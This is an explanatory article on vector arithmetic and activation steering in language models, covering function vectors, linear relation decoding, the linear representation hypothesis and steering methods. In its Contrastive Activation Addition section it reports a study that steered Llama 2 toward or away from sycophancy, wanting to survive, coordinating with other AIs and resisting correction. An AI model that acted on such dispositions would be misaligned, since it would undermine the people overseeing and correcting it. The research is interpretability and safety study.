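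Later models of this kind have done badly in such comparisons. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models on predicting the effect of altering two genes at once. One was CPA, a successor to scGen that also adds treatment vectors in a latent space. The simple baseline added the changes measured when each gene was altered alone, on a logarithmic scale. None of the seven models beat it. The study didn't test scGen, and predicting the effect of a known treatment in a new type of cell is a different task, so the result doesn't overturn the 2019 predictions. It does mean that a learned latent space has to outperform addition on the original measurements before the prediction can be credited to it.

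## Vector arithmetic inside language models

In all the work described so far, a person chose the vectors and did the arithmetic. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines whether language models do something similar on their own when they answer a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?" It covers models from 124 million parameters (the smallest GPT-2) to 176 billion (BLOOM), and focuses on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers.

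### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, researchers can convert it into word probabilities after any layer, not just the last, and see which word would come out if the model stopped there. Merullo and colleagues did this at the position where the answer should appear. They used two prompts that asked for the capital of Poland after a solved example about Somalia. One of them also stated both capitals at the start. With the layers numbered from 0, these were the most likely words:

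| layer | answer not in the prompt | answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16–18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19–23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

In the middle column, the country appears first and its capital replaces it at layer 19. The change happens in that layer's feed-forward network, the part of a layer that works on one position at a time. The network adds its output o to the residual stream:

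vector that decodes to "Poland" + o = vector that decodes to "Warsaw"

Merullo and colleagues saw the same switch when models capitalised words or put verbs into the past tense. The switch occurred at a similar relative depth in models of very different sizes and was clearer in the larger ones.

The feed-forward network computes o from a vector that contains "Poland", so o could still be specific to Warsaw rather than a general offset from countries to capitals. To test this, Merullo and colleagues saved o and used it in an unrelated text. They repeated the words "table mug free China" so that the model would predict "China" next. When they replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward networks with o, the most likely next word became "Beijing".

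Across all the countries, the correct capital ranked first 21.3% of the time, and its average rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. The vector for capitalising a word succeeded 53.5% of the time, and the vector for the past tense succeeded 7.8% of the time. Subtracting the capitalising vector produced lower-case words.

These rates are low, but the test was demanding. Each vector came from a single prompt, and the answer could be any word in the vocabulary, including "China". In about 37% of cases the capital vector had no real effect, and the most likely word was typically still the country, much as Linzen's program kept returning b. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had never properly learned some of the capitals.

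A bigger limitation is that the results didn't transfer well to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The capitalising vector worked well there, but the other two had only weak effects. Even in GPT-2 Medium, replacing the output of one layer moved the right answer up the model's ranking but not to the top, which suggests that several layers make similar additions.

### Answers that are already in the prompt

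When the prompt stated the answer, "Warsaw" appeared at layer 16 and "Poland" never came first. A model can answer such a prompt by copying a word from earlier in the text. Its attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, do this copying.

If so, removing feed-forward networks should do much less damage when copying is enough. Merullo and colleagues tested this with questions about the colours of objects. When the solved example in the prompt ended in "Silver", the model had to turn "brown" from the prompt into "Brown". When it ended in "silver", the model could just copy "brown". Removing 24 of BLOOM's feed-forward networks, which together hold 39 billion parameters, cut accuracy on the capitalised version to 1%, but accuracy on the lower-case version fell by only 17%. So recalling or transforming a word depends on these networks much more than copying does,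 although removing whole networks can't show that the models specifically need the vector addition.

The switch also seems to be limited to relations in which each input has its own output. For nationalities, official languages and kinds of animal, the word in the question never ranked first before the answer did. GPT-2 Medium still named the right nationality 73% of the time, so it must have reached those answers some other way. Even for noun plurals, which are one-to-one, the pattern appeared only sometimes.

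### Vectors that carry a task

A model must identify the task from the prompt before it can apply the step from country to capital. In these prompts, the only clue may be a few solved examples. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single vector can hold what the model learns from the examples. Take the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which should continue with "Yellow". Their procedure was:

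1. Run the model on the examples with a dummy word, such as "Plum", in place of "Corn".
2. Save the activation at the last arrow, partway through the network. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and replace the activation at the arrow in the same layer with the saved one.

The dummy word keeps information about corn out of the vector, and the second run does not include the examples. Across 18 simple tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this method kept 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or a vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

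Hendel and colleagues also tested cases where the examples and the vector conflicted. They gave LLaMA examples of changing verbs to the past tense, but inserted the vector for changing them to "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

This is replacement rather than addition. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found vectors that work when added. They started from the attention heads, because those carry information from the examples to the last position, and measured what each head contributes:

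1. Run the model on many prompts for a task, and average each head's output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Pick the heads with the largest average effect over all tasks, and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector.

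Ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads were enough to build a function vector. Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through the network and tested it on six tasks, using only questions the model could answer when given ten good examples.

| GPT-J | shuffled examples | no examples |
|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| average activation of a whole layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
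| function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

In the much larger Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym vector made GPT-J produce the opposite of x 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it.

### Function vectors are not word offsets

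No single offset can turn words into their antonyms in both directions, yet one function vector did. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in later layers rather than moving a word's vector directly to its antonym. This is supported by the fact that adding a function vector had a strong effect in the early and middle layers and almost none near the end, whereas Merullo and colleagues' updates worked best in late layers.

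Function vectors might also work simply by making likely answers more probable. Decoding the vector for capitals gives words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues built new vectors that gave the top 100 words the same probabilities as the original vectors did. With the new vectors, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so the original must contain much more than a list of likely words. Accuracy on capitals fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%. Favouring the names of capitals apparently accounts for a good part of that accuracy, so the capital vector may be closer to an ordinary offset.

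Although function vectors aren't word offsets, they can form parallelograms of their own. Given a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues calculated

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

and used the result to ask for the capital of the last country. They did the same with other tasks on the last item:

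| task on the last item | ten examples in the prompt | function vector for the task | sum of three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| give the first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

In seven of the eight tasks Todd and colleagues tried, the sum did better than the vector taken directly from examples, though sometimes only slightly. In three it also did better than putting ten examples in the prompt. They suggest that choosing a word from the list and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms, which would let one vector trigger both. That fits the good results, but it doesn't explain why the sum does so badly with French.

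Later work has partly confirmed these findings. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors and task vectors capture similar information, but that function vectors did not get Google's Gemma 3 models to perform tasks without examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the task vectors formed in ordinary training are often weak and mixed with information about the question, and proposes a training method that makes them stronger and cleaner.

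*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If that is right, inserting one is a little like showing the model a single blended example. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) takes each head's deviation from its expected average output and adds those deviations to the residual stream. This restores the subtraction missing from Todd and colleagues' sum of averages, and it needs no shuffled prompts.

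### From an offset to a matrix

An offset moves every word by the same amount. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible rule. Let s be the activation at the last token of a subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer. Let o be the activation from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet", after "Miles Davis plays the". The offset rule is o = s + b, and theirs is

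o = Ws + b

where W is a matrix, a table of weights that can keep, drop or mix the entries of s.

The matrix W can map different vectors to the same point, which adding an offset cannot do. Suppose the first entry of s records a musician's instrument and the second a home town. Two trumpeters from different towns might be (1, 3) and (1, −2). Adding the same offset to both leaves them five units apart, but a matrix that keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero sends both to (1, 0), which can stand for "trumpet". A matrix can also reverse the sign of an entry, so it can represent opposites.

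Hernandez and colleagues didn't train W. They calculated it from the model by treating the computation from s to o as a function F and approximating it near a known subject s₀:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

J contains the derivatives of F, which measure how much each output entry changes when an input entry changes slightly. They averaged J and the term in brackets over eight examples to get W and b. The resulting W underestimated how much the output changes, so they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. This raised the average share of matching predictions from 43% to 59%.

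They tried 47 relations and counted only facts that the model already got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. The results varied widely:

| relation (GPT-J) | same answer as the full model |
|---|---|
| adjective to superlative | 92–93% |
| country to capital | 84–87% |
| athlete to sport | 78–81% |
| person to occupation | 41–46% |
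| company to chief executive | under 6% |

The ranges come from different wordings of the prompt. The offset rule s + b and a matrix fitted by regression to the same eight examples both did worse in every category of relation.

The relations that failed most often had names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer. GPT-J correctly named dozens of chief executives, so it must have retrieved them in a more complex way.

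To check that the formula describes something the model uses, they ran it in reverse. If W turns a change in s into a change in o, its inverse gives the change in s needed for a new answer:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The inverse is approximate and ignores the weakest directions in W, because those mostly contain noise. Adding Δs to the activation for "Miles Davis" made GPT-J continue with "guitar". Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average.

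The formula can also recover facts that the model fails to output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a prompt that stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the sentence a third time. On prompts like this, the model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time, but applying the formula to the activation for the subject ("England" in this example) ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

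### Parallelograms in Llama 2

Hernandez and colleagues' results suggest that a plain offset fails partly because a word's activation contains much more than the relation in question. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested this idea with Mikolov and colleagues' original analogies on Llama-2-7b, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

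In one experiment, researchers put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for countries and cities, and saved the activation at the word's last token. They then calculated Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest word was Beijing. With these raw activations, the method was right for 47% of capitals.

To isolate the meaning of a word, they used two kinds of attention head that they had identified in earlier work. Concept heads copy the meaning of a word from earlier in the text, and token heads copy its exact spelling. Each head has a value matrix V and an output matrix O. Multiplying an activation by OV gives what the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to that word. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

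L = Σ OV

They multiplied every activation by L and repeated the arithmetic:

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China ≈ L·Beijing

Accuracy on capitals rose to 80%, about as high as when the model was given five examples first. Concept heads also helped with family words such as uncle and aunt. For changes in spelling, such as code : coding, a matrix built from token heads worked better, raising accuracy from about 30% to about 80%, according to Feucht and colleagues. Noun plurals worked with either matrix, but verb forms such as search : searches worked only with token heads, perhaps because the final "s" adds little to a verb's meaning.

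Feucht and colleagues explain the poor results on raw activations as interference from irrelevant information. A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each activation is a meaning part plus a spelling part. The meaning parts form a perfect parallelogram in which the step from country to capital has length 1. The spelling parts all have length 0.8 and are at right angles to one another. In Athens − Greece + China, the meaning parts add up to exactly Beijing's, but the spelling parts don't cancel. The distance from the sum to Beijing is

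√(4 × 0.8²) = 1.6

and the distance to China is

√(1² + 2 × 0.8²) = 1.51

so the nearest word is China. Without the spelling parts, the distances are 0 and 1, and Beijing wins. In this example the parallelogram was there all along, and a test on the full vectors missed it.

The matrix L sums 80 heads, so it can use all 4,096 dimensions. But when Feucht and colleagues kept only its 256 strongest directions, accuracy didn't fall. The choice of heads also mattered for most tasks. Summing all the model's heads gave worse results except on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

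The method did badly on opposites, as expected, and on many relations in which several words share an answer. It was also surprisingly weak on some changes that look simple, such as forming present participles, where the nearest word was often one from the question. Feucht and colleagues allowed those words as answers, which makes their scoring stricter than Google's, but they searched only the words in each task rather than a whole vocabulary. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly with those for word2vec.

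They also speculate that Merullo and colleagues' feed-forward updates may be the same vectors as Athens − Greece after multiplication by L, because those updates occur after the concept heads have finished copying. No experiment has tested this, and the two studies used different models.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers now describe results like these as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known wording, from Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022), the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

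The strong version of the claim is that models represent all features this way, and the weak version is that they represent some features this way. Researchers have found exceptions to the strong version, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a failure with one feature or model doesn't rule out success with another. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

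How accurately a linear classifier detects a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When they trained linear classifiers to tell black pieces from white ones, accuracy was 62–75%. When they trained them to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

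### Park's formal version

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch made the hypothesis more precise in 2023. In their set-up, the probability of the next word y after a text x is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the model's final activation and γ(y) is a fixed output vector for each word. They define a concept such as gender by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, like king and queen. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, Park and colleagues' version of the hypothesis consists of three claims:

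1. The offsets γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point in one direction, g.
2. A linear classifier can read the concept from λ(x).
3. Adding a vector to λ(x) can change the concept.

The second claim follows from the first, because the denominators of the two probabilities cancel:

log[ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a positive multiple of λ(x) · g, so this dot product measures how strongly the model favours the female word.

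Adding any vector u with u · g > 0, where g is the direction for gender, makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it may also change other things. Park and colleagues want an edit that doesn't change any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is English or French. They call such concepts causally separable. If h is the direction for language, u must satisfy u · h = 0.

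Using g itself as u may not work, even though gender and language are unrelated, because the model's behaviour doesn't determine whether g and h are perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an invertible change of coordinates leaves the output probabilities the same if the activations change to match.

For example, let g = (1, 0) and h = (0, 1). If we replace every output vector (p, q) with (p + q, q) and every activation (p, q) with (p, q − p), the activation (2, 3) becomes (2, 1), g stays the same and h becomes (1, 1). The dot products with g and h are still 2 and 3, so the model makes the same predictions. But the angle between g and h falls from 90° to 45°, and adding g to an activation now makes French words more likely as well as female ones. In the new coordinates, the edit that favors only female words is (1, −1), whose dot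 product is 1 with g and 0 with h.

Park and colleagues' solution is a different way of multiplying vectors, the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes the usual form, which corrects for the covariance matrix Σ of the output vectors:

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

The formula u = Σ⁻¹g converts g, the direction that reads a concept, into u, the vector to add to change it. A change of coordinates changes both g and Σ, but the two changes cancel, so the product still represents the same vector. If Σ is the identity matrix in the original coordinates of the example, the formula gives (1, −1) in the new ones.

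Park and colleagues tested the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B and found linear directions for concepts including gender, plurals, translation and capitals, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. Directions for separable concepts were close to perpendicular under the new inner product.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. Lee and colleagues cite work by Satvik Golechha and others showing that random concepts also come out nearly perpendicular, and that the correction by Σ can produce this even for concepts that aren't separable.

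People also often use the formal version to support claims it doesn't cover. It applies only to the last layer, but most edits are made in the middle of the network. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that the method requires binary concepts and pairs of single-token words. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. For instance, a hypothesis that considers only predictions would treat the two sets of coordinates in the example above as the same, while one that considers angles would not.

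### Why concepts might become directions

One explanation starts from the same softmax. Suppose the ratio rule behind GloVe holds for next-word predictions, so that in every context x

P(queen | x) / P(king | x) = P(woman | x) / P(man | x)

Taking logarithms gives

λ(x) · [γ(queen) − γ(king) − γ(woman) + γ(man)] = 0

If the activations λ(x) span the space, only the zero vector has a dot product of 0 with all of them. The expression in brackets must then be zero, and the four output vectors form an exact parallelogram. Real text will follow the ratio rule only roughly, and the argument does not cover middle layers.

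*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) develops a fuller theory. According to Lee and colleagues, it shows that the softmax and the usual training loss encourage linear structure, though again only in the last layer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises a 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. The coordinate example suggests why, since changing coordinates altered the angle between g and h but would have kept two parallel offsets parallel.

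For facts stored in earlier layers, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers a theory of a one-layer transformer. It predicts that a subject's vector contains the answer to each relation as a part that a linear map can extract. The paper tests this on full-sized language models by training linear maps on some subjects and applying them to others. The score is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so a perfect score is 1. In the best layer, it was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. These results partly support the prediction, but a trained map can find information that the model itself doesn't use.

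A 2025 study by Merullo and others, cited by Lee and colleagues, may explain why capitals work so much better than chief executives. It found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in text, and none for relations where they rarely do. This can be compatible with Korchinski and colleagues' finding that word analogies survive even when the related pairs never occur together. Gender affects a word's neighbours throughout the vocabulary, while few words other than a chief executive's name reveal who runs a company. A model may therefore need training text that mentions a company and its chief executive together many times before a linear map can recover the name.

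## Steering a language model by adding a vector

About a year before the work on function vectors, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that would make a model write one particular sentence. They called them steering vectors. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and left its weights unchanged. For each target sentence, their program did the following:

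1. Start with a random vector z.
2. Add z to the activations at a chosen point in the network, and calculate the probability that the model gives to the target sentence.
3. Change z slightly in the direction that raises this probability, and repeat.

They then gave the model only z and a marker for the start of a text, and let it choose the most likely token at each step. They tested this on 64 sentences each from films, books, news and Wikipedia. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measures how many short runs of words the output shares with the target:

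| where z was added | BLEU |
|---|---|
| input word vectors, every position | 34.0 |
| layer 6, every position | 100.0 |
| layer 6, first position only | 99.8 |
| just before the output, every position | 6.7 |

Real sentences were easier to recover than shuffled ones, which were easier than random words. So z relies on what the model has learned about English rather than simply storing a string of tokens.

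Subramani and colleagues then did arithmetic with these vectors. They found a steering vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, and calculated the difference between the two groups' means. To change a new sentence, they added λ times this difference to the sentence's own vector, just as others had added a smile to the latent vector of a face. With λ at 0.5 or 1, "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same, and at 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty". Changing positive sentences to negative was less reliable. At 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became a sentence that kept repeating "bitter", though at 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant".

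Overall, the method did about as well as autoencoders built to change a text's style. But every new sentence needs its own optimisation, and the space of steering vectors is less orderly than the latent space of a VAE. When Subramani and colleagues drew 24 random vectors from a distribution with the same average and spread as the real ones, only five produced full sentences.

### The simplest case: the last layer

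The effect of adding a vector is easiest to calculate at the last layer. If we ignore normalisation, Park and colleagues' formula for "queen" and "king" gives the log-odds between any two tokens, where h is the final activation and u₁ and u₂ are the tokens' output vectors:

log(P₁ / P₂) = h · (u₁ − u₂)

Adding cv to h changes the log-odds by

c v · (u₁ − u₂)

The change in log-odds is proportional to c and doesn't depend on h. Suppose the model is choosing between "good" and "bad", each with a probability of 50%, and v · (u₁ − u₂) is 0.5. With c = 4, the log-odds rise from 0 to 2, and the probability of "good" rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Another increase of 2 raises it only to 98%. If "good" had started at 1%, the first increase would have raised it to just 7%. The same vector can therefore have very different effects on the probabilities of different answers, even when it changes their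 log-odds by the same amount.

This also suggests why steering just before the output worked badly for whole sentences. To write "the dog barked", the model must give "the" a higher probability than "dog" at the first step and a lower one at the second. A fixed vector at the output shifts the log-odds between these words by the same amount at both steps, so it can't determine their order.

In earlier layers, the effect is no longer proportional to c. One reason is that each layer rescales activations to a standard length before using them. Suppose h and v both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the model rescales h + cv to length 1:

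| c | part along v | part along h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Raising the coefficient from 2 to 10 adds little along v but removes most of what the activation held before, which is one way a large coefficient can ruin the text.

Feed-forward networks also respond unevenly. For example, suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 3). If x is 1, raising it by 1 or 2 has no effect, while raising it by 4 gives an output of 2. In another text, x might already be 3, so even a small increase has an effect. Attention also copies part of the added vector to other positions, in amounts that depend on the text. For a small enough c, the change is still roughly proportional to c, but its size varies from one text to another.

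### Two prompts and a subtraction

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, found a way to calculate steering vectors without optimisation. Their method, Activation Addition, takes two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt, and save the residual stream just before layer l.
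3. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", position by position.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt. Just before layer l, add c times the difference to the first few positions.
5. Let the model finish its calculation and write the rest of the text.

Without the vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The vector is added only at the beginning of the prompt, so it affects later tokens through attention.

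"Love" alone worked much less well. One likely reason is that its activation contains a large part that any word would produce, and multiplying by c enlarges that part too. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" cancels this shared part.

Turner and colleagues trace the idea to the smile vectors of Larsen and White and to Mikolov's word analogies. White averaged thousands of photographs, but they used a single pair of prompts for each vector. They found most of these pairs within minutes. Each published example is the best of the first three completions, so the examples show what the method can do rather than how often it works.

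In one of their tests, GPT-2-XL continued a sentence about talking to a friend. Adding a vector for weddings at layer 6 raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

For sentiment, they gave two larger models the beginnings of film reviews and counted how often a separate classifier judged the continuation to have the opposite sentiment. They also measured disfluency as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words another model would be choosing from at each step.

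| | opposite sentiment, no vector | with vector | disfluency, no vector | with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

The vector changed the sentiment in all four cases, but it also made the text less fluent. The effect on toxicity was smaller. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3.

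To check for damage to general knowledge, Turner and colleagues had GPT-2-XL complete nearly 30,000 factual sentences with and without the wedding vector. The right answers ranked about as high either way. However, they didn't test reasoning, and the disfluency figures suggest that stronger edits make the model's output worse.

### More than a word offset

An experiment by Turner and colleagues suggests that Activation Addition is more than the word2vec operation in a new place, even when it starts from single words. For "Anger" − "Calm", they usually took the difference between the words' activations just before layer 20 of GPT-2-XL and added it there. When they instead added the difference between the words' input vectors, the closest thing the model has to word2vec vectors, the text was hardly any angrier. A difference taken before layer 2 had some effect, but less than the usual vector.

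Vectors from the early layers are shorter, which could partly explain why they steer less well. But when the researchers lengthened the layer 2 vector to match the one from layer 20, it still worked less well, so the layers in between seem to add something that steering needs.

Adding the vector also affects the model differently from adding a word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on sentences from the web, either with the wedding vector added or with the word "weddings" placed in front. On sentences from documents about weddings, the vector reduced perplexity by 12.5% and the word reduced it by 11%. On other sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, while the word raised it by 13%.

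Some vectors failed. One was meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose, but it produced garbled text. The team also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French. When they subtracted "My name is" from "Je m'appelle", the model continued in English with "the 'appelle' is a mare". The two phrases differ in their specific words as well as their language, and the model seems to have picked up the unfamiliar word rather than the language. A reader later reported success with sentences that began in English and switched to French.

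### Averaging many pairs

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one to steer behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction or changes from people). One question was whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang, with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". To make a pair, they ended one copy of the question with "A" and the other with "B". They recorded the activation at the answer letter in each copy, subtracted the activation for the opposite behaviour from the activation for the target behaviour, and averaged the differences across all pairs.

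Let pᵢ be the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour in question i, and nᵢ the activation for the other answer. The mean of the paired differences is

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ) = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ nᵢ

which is the difference of means. For example, let p₁ = (5, 1), n₁ = (3, 0), p₂ = (2, 4) and n₂ = (0, 3). Both differences are (2, 1), so their mean is too. If someone mixed up the pairs, the differences would be (5, −2) and (−1, 4), but their mean would still be (2, 1).

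So it makes no difference which answer is matched with which, as long as both averages cover the same questions. Anything a question contributes equally to both answers then cancels. White had done the same thing when he subtracted the mean of his original photographs from the mean of blurred copies. The letters also cancel if "A" shows the behaviour in half the questions. Otherwise the steering vector would partly be a vector for the letter.

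Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while the model writes its answer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies the method to models of up to 70 billion parameters, but adds the vector at every position, including the prompt.

The following table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer showing each behaviour, over 50 new questions:

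| | vector subtracted | no vector | vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Adding the vector strengthened every behaviour except sycophancy. The effects were often lopsided. For corrigibility, adding the vector raises the log-odds of the average by 1.3, while subtracting it lowers them by only 0.5. In the last-layer calculation, the two shifts would be equal for each question. (Averaging over questions can distort such figures, so this isn't a clean test.)

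A model's multiple-choice answers don't always predict its open-ended ones. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the 7B model's open-ended answers out of 10 for how strongly they showed each behaviour. Adding the sycophancy vector raised the average sycophancy rating from 0.58 to 1.26. In one example, with the vector at twice the usual strength, the model called eating only dessert "a great idea". Adding the refusal vector left the average refusal rating unchanged at 4.62.

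They also tested whether steering hurt the model's performance on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, which they cut down to two options each. The average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They concluded that steering has no significant effect on performance. But guessing between two options gives 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which lowered the average from 0.63 to 0.57, removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. Most of the other changes were much smaller.

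Steering worked best at layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. A vector taken from layer 13 of the smaller model also worked in earlier layers, but its effect dropped sharply at about layer 17. By that point, the model may already have used the information that the vector changes.

### Changing selected attention heads

Six months earlier, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had added vectors to the outputs of individual attention heads, to make models answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with several true and false answers to each. Their procedure was:

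1. Run the model on each question followed by one of its answers, and save every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones.
3. Keep the 48 heads whose classifiers are most accurate on held-out examples. (The best one in LLaMA 7B reached 83.3%.)
4. For each of these heads, calculate the mean output for true answers minus the mean for false ones.
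5. Whenever the model predicts a token, shift each head's output in that direction by α times the standard deviation of its outputs along it.

Li and colleagues also tried other directions, each at the strength that worked best for it. The score counts answers that are both true and informative, since a model could otherwise do well by always replying "I have no comment".

| direction added to LLaMA 7B | α | true and informative |
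|---|---|---|
| none | – | 30.5% |
| random | 20 | 31.2% |
| the classifier's own direction | 15 | 34.8% |
| difference of means | 20 | 42.3% |

The direction trained to detect true answers is worse at producing them, probably because a classifier also uses numbers that don't differ between the groups, like the second number in the earlier example with gendered words. In that example, adding the classifier's direction would lower the second number unnecessarily, whereas adding the difference of means would move the average of one group to the average of the other.

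The method had a larger effect on models trained further to follow instructions. With α = 15, it raised the score of one such model, Alpaca, from 32.5% to 65.1%. For another, Vicuna, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. The combined score is the product of truthfulness and informativeness, so informativeness must have fallen from about 93% to 84%, and some of the gain in truthfulness came from less informative answers.

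Without further adjustment, the vectors also raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice versions of three tests other than TruthfulQA by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

Because the added vector is the same at every token, Li and colleagues could also build it into the model permanently by changing the layers' biases, the fixed vectors that layers can add to their outputs. The edited model runs at its normal speed.

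### What to subtract when there is no opposite

Some properties, such as belonging to the fantasy genre, have no natural opposite. For these, Ole Jorgensen and colleagues proposed mean-centring in 2023. They average the activations for texts with the property and subtract the average for a broad sample of ordinary text.

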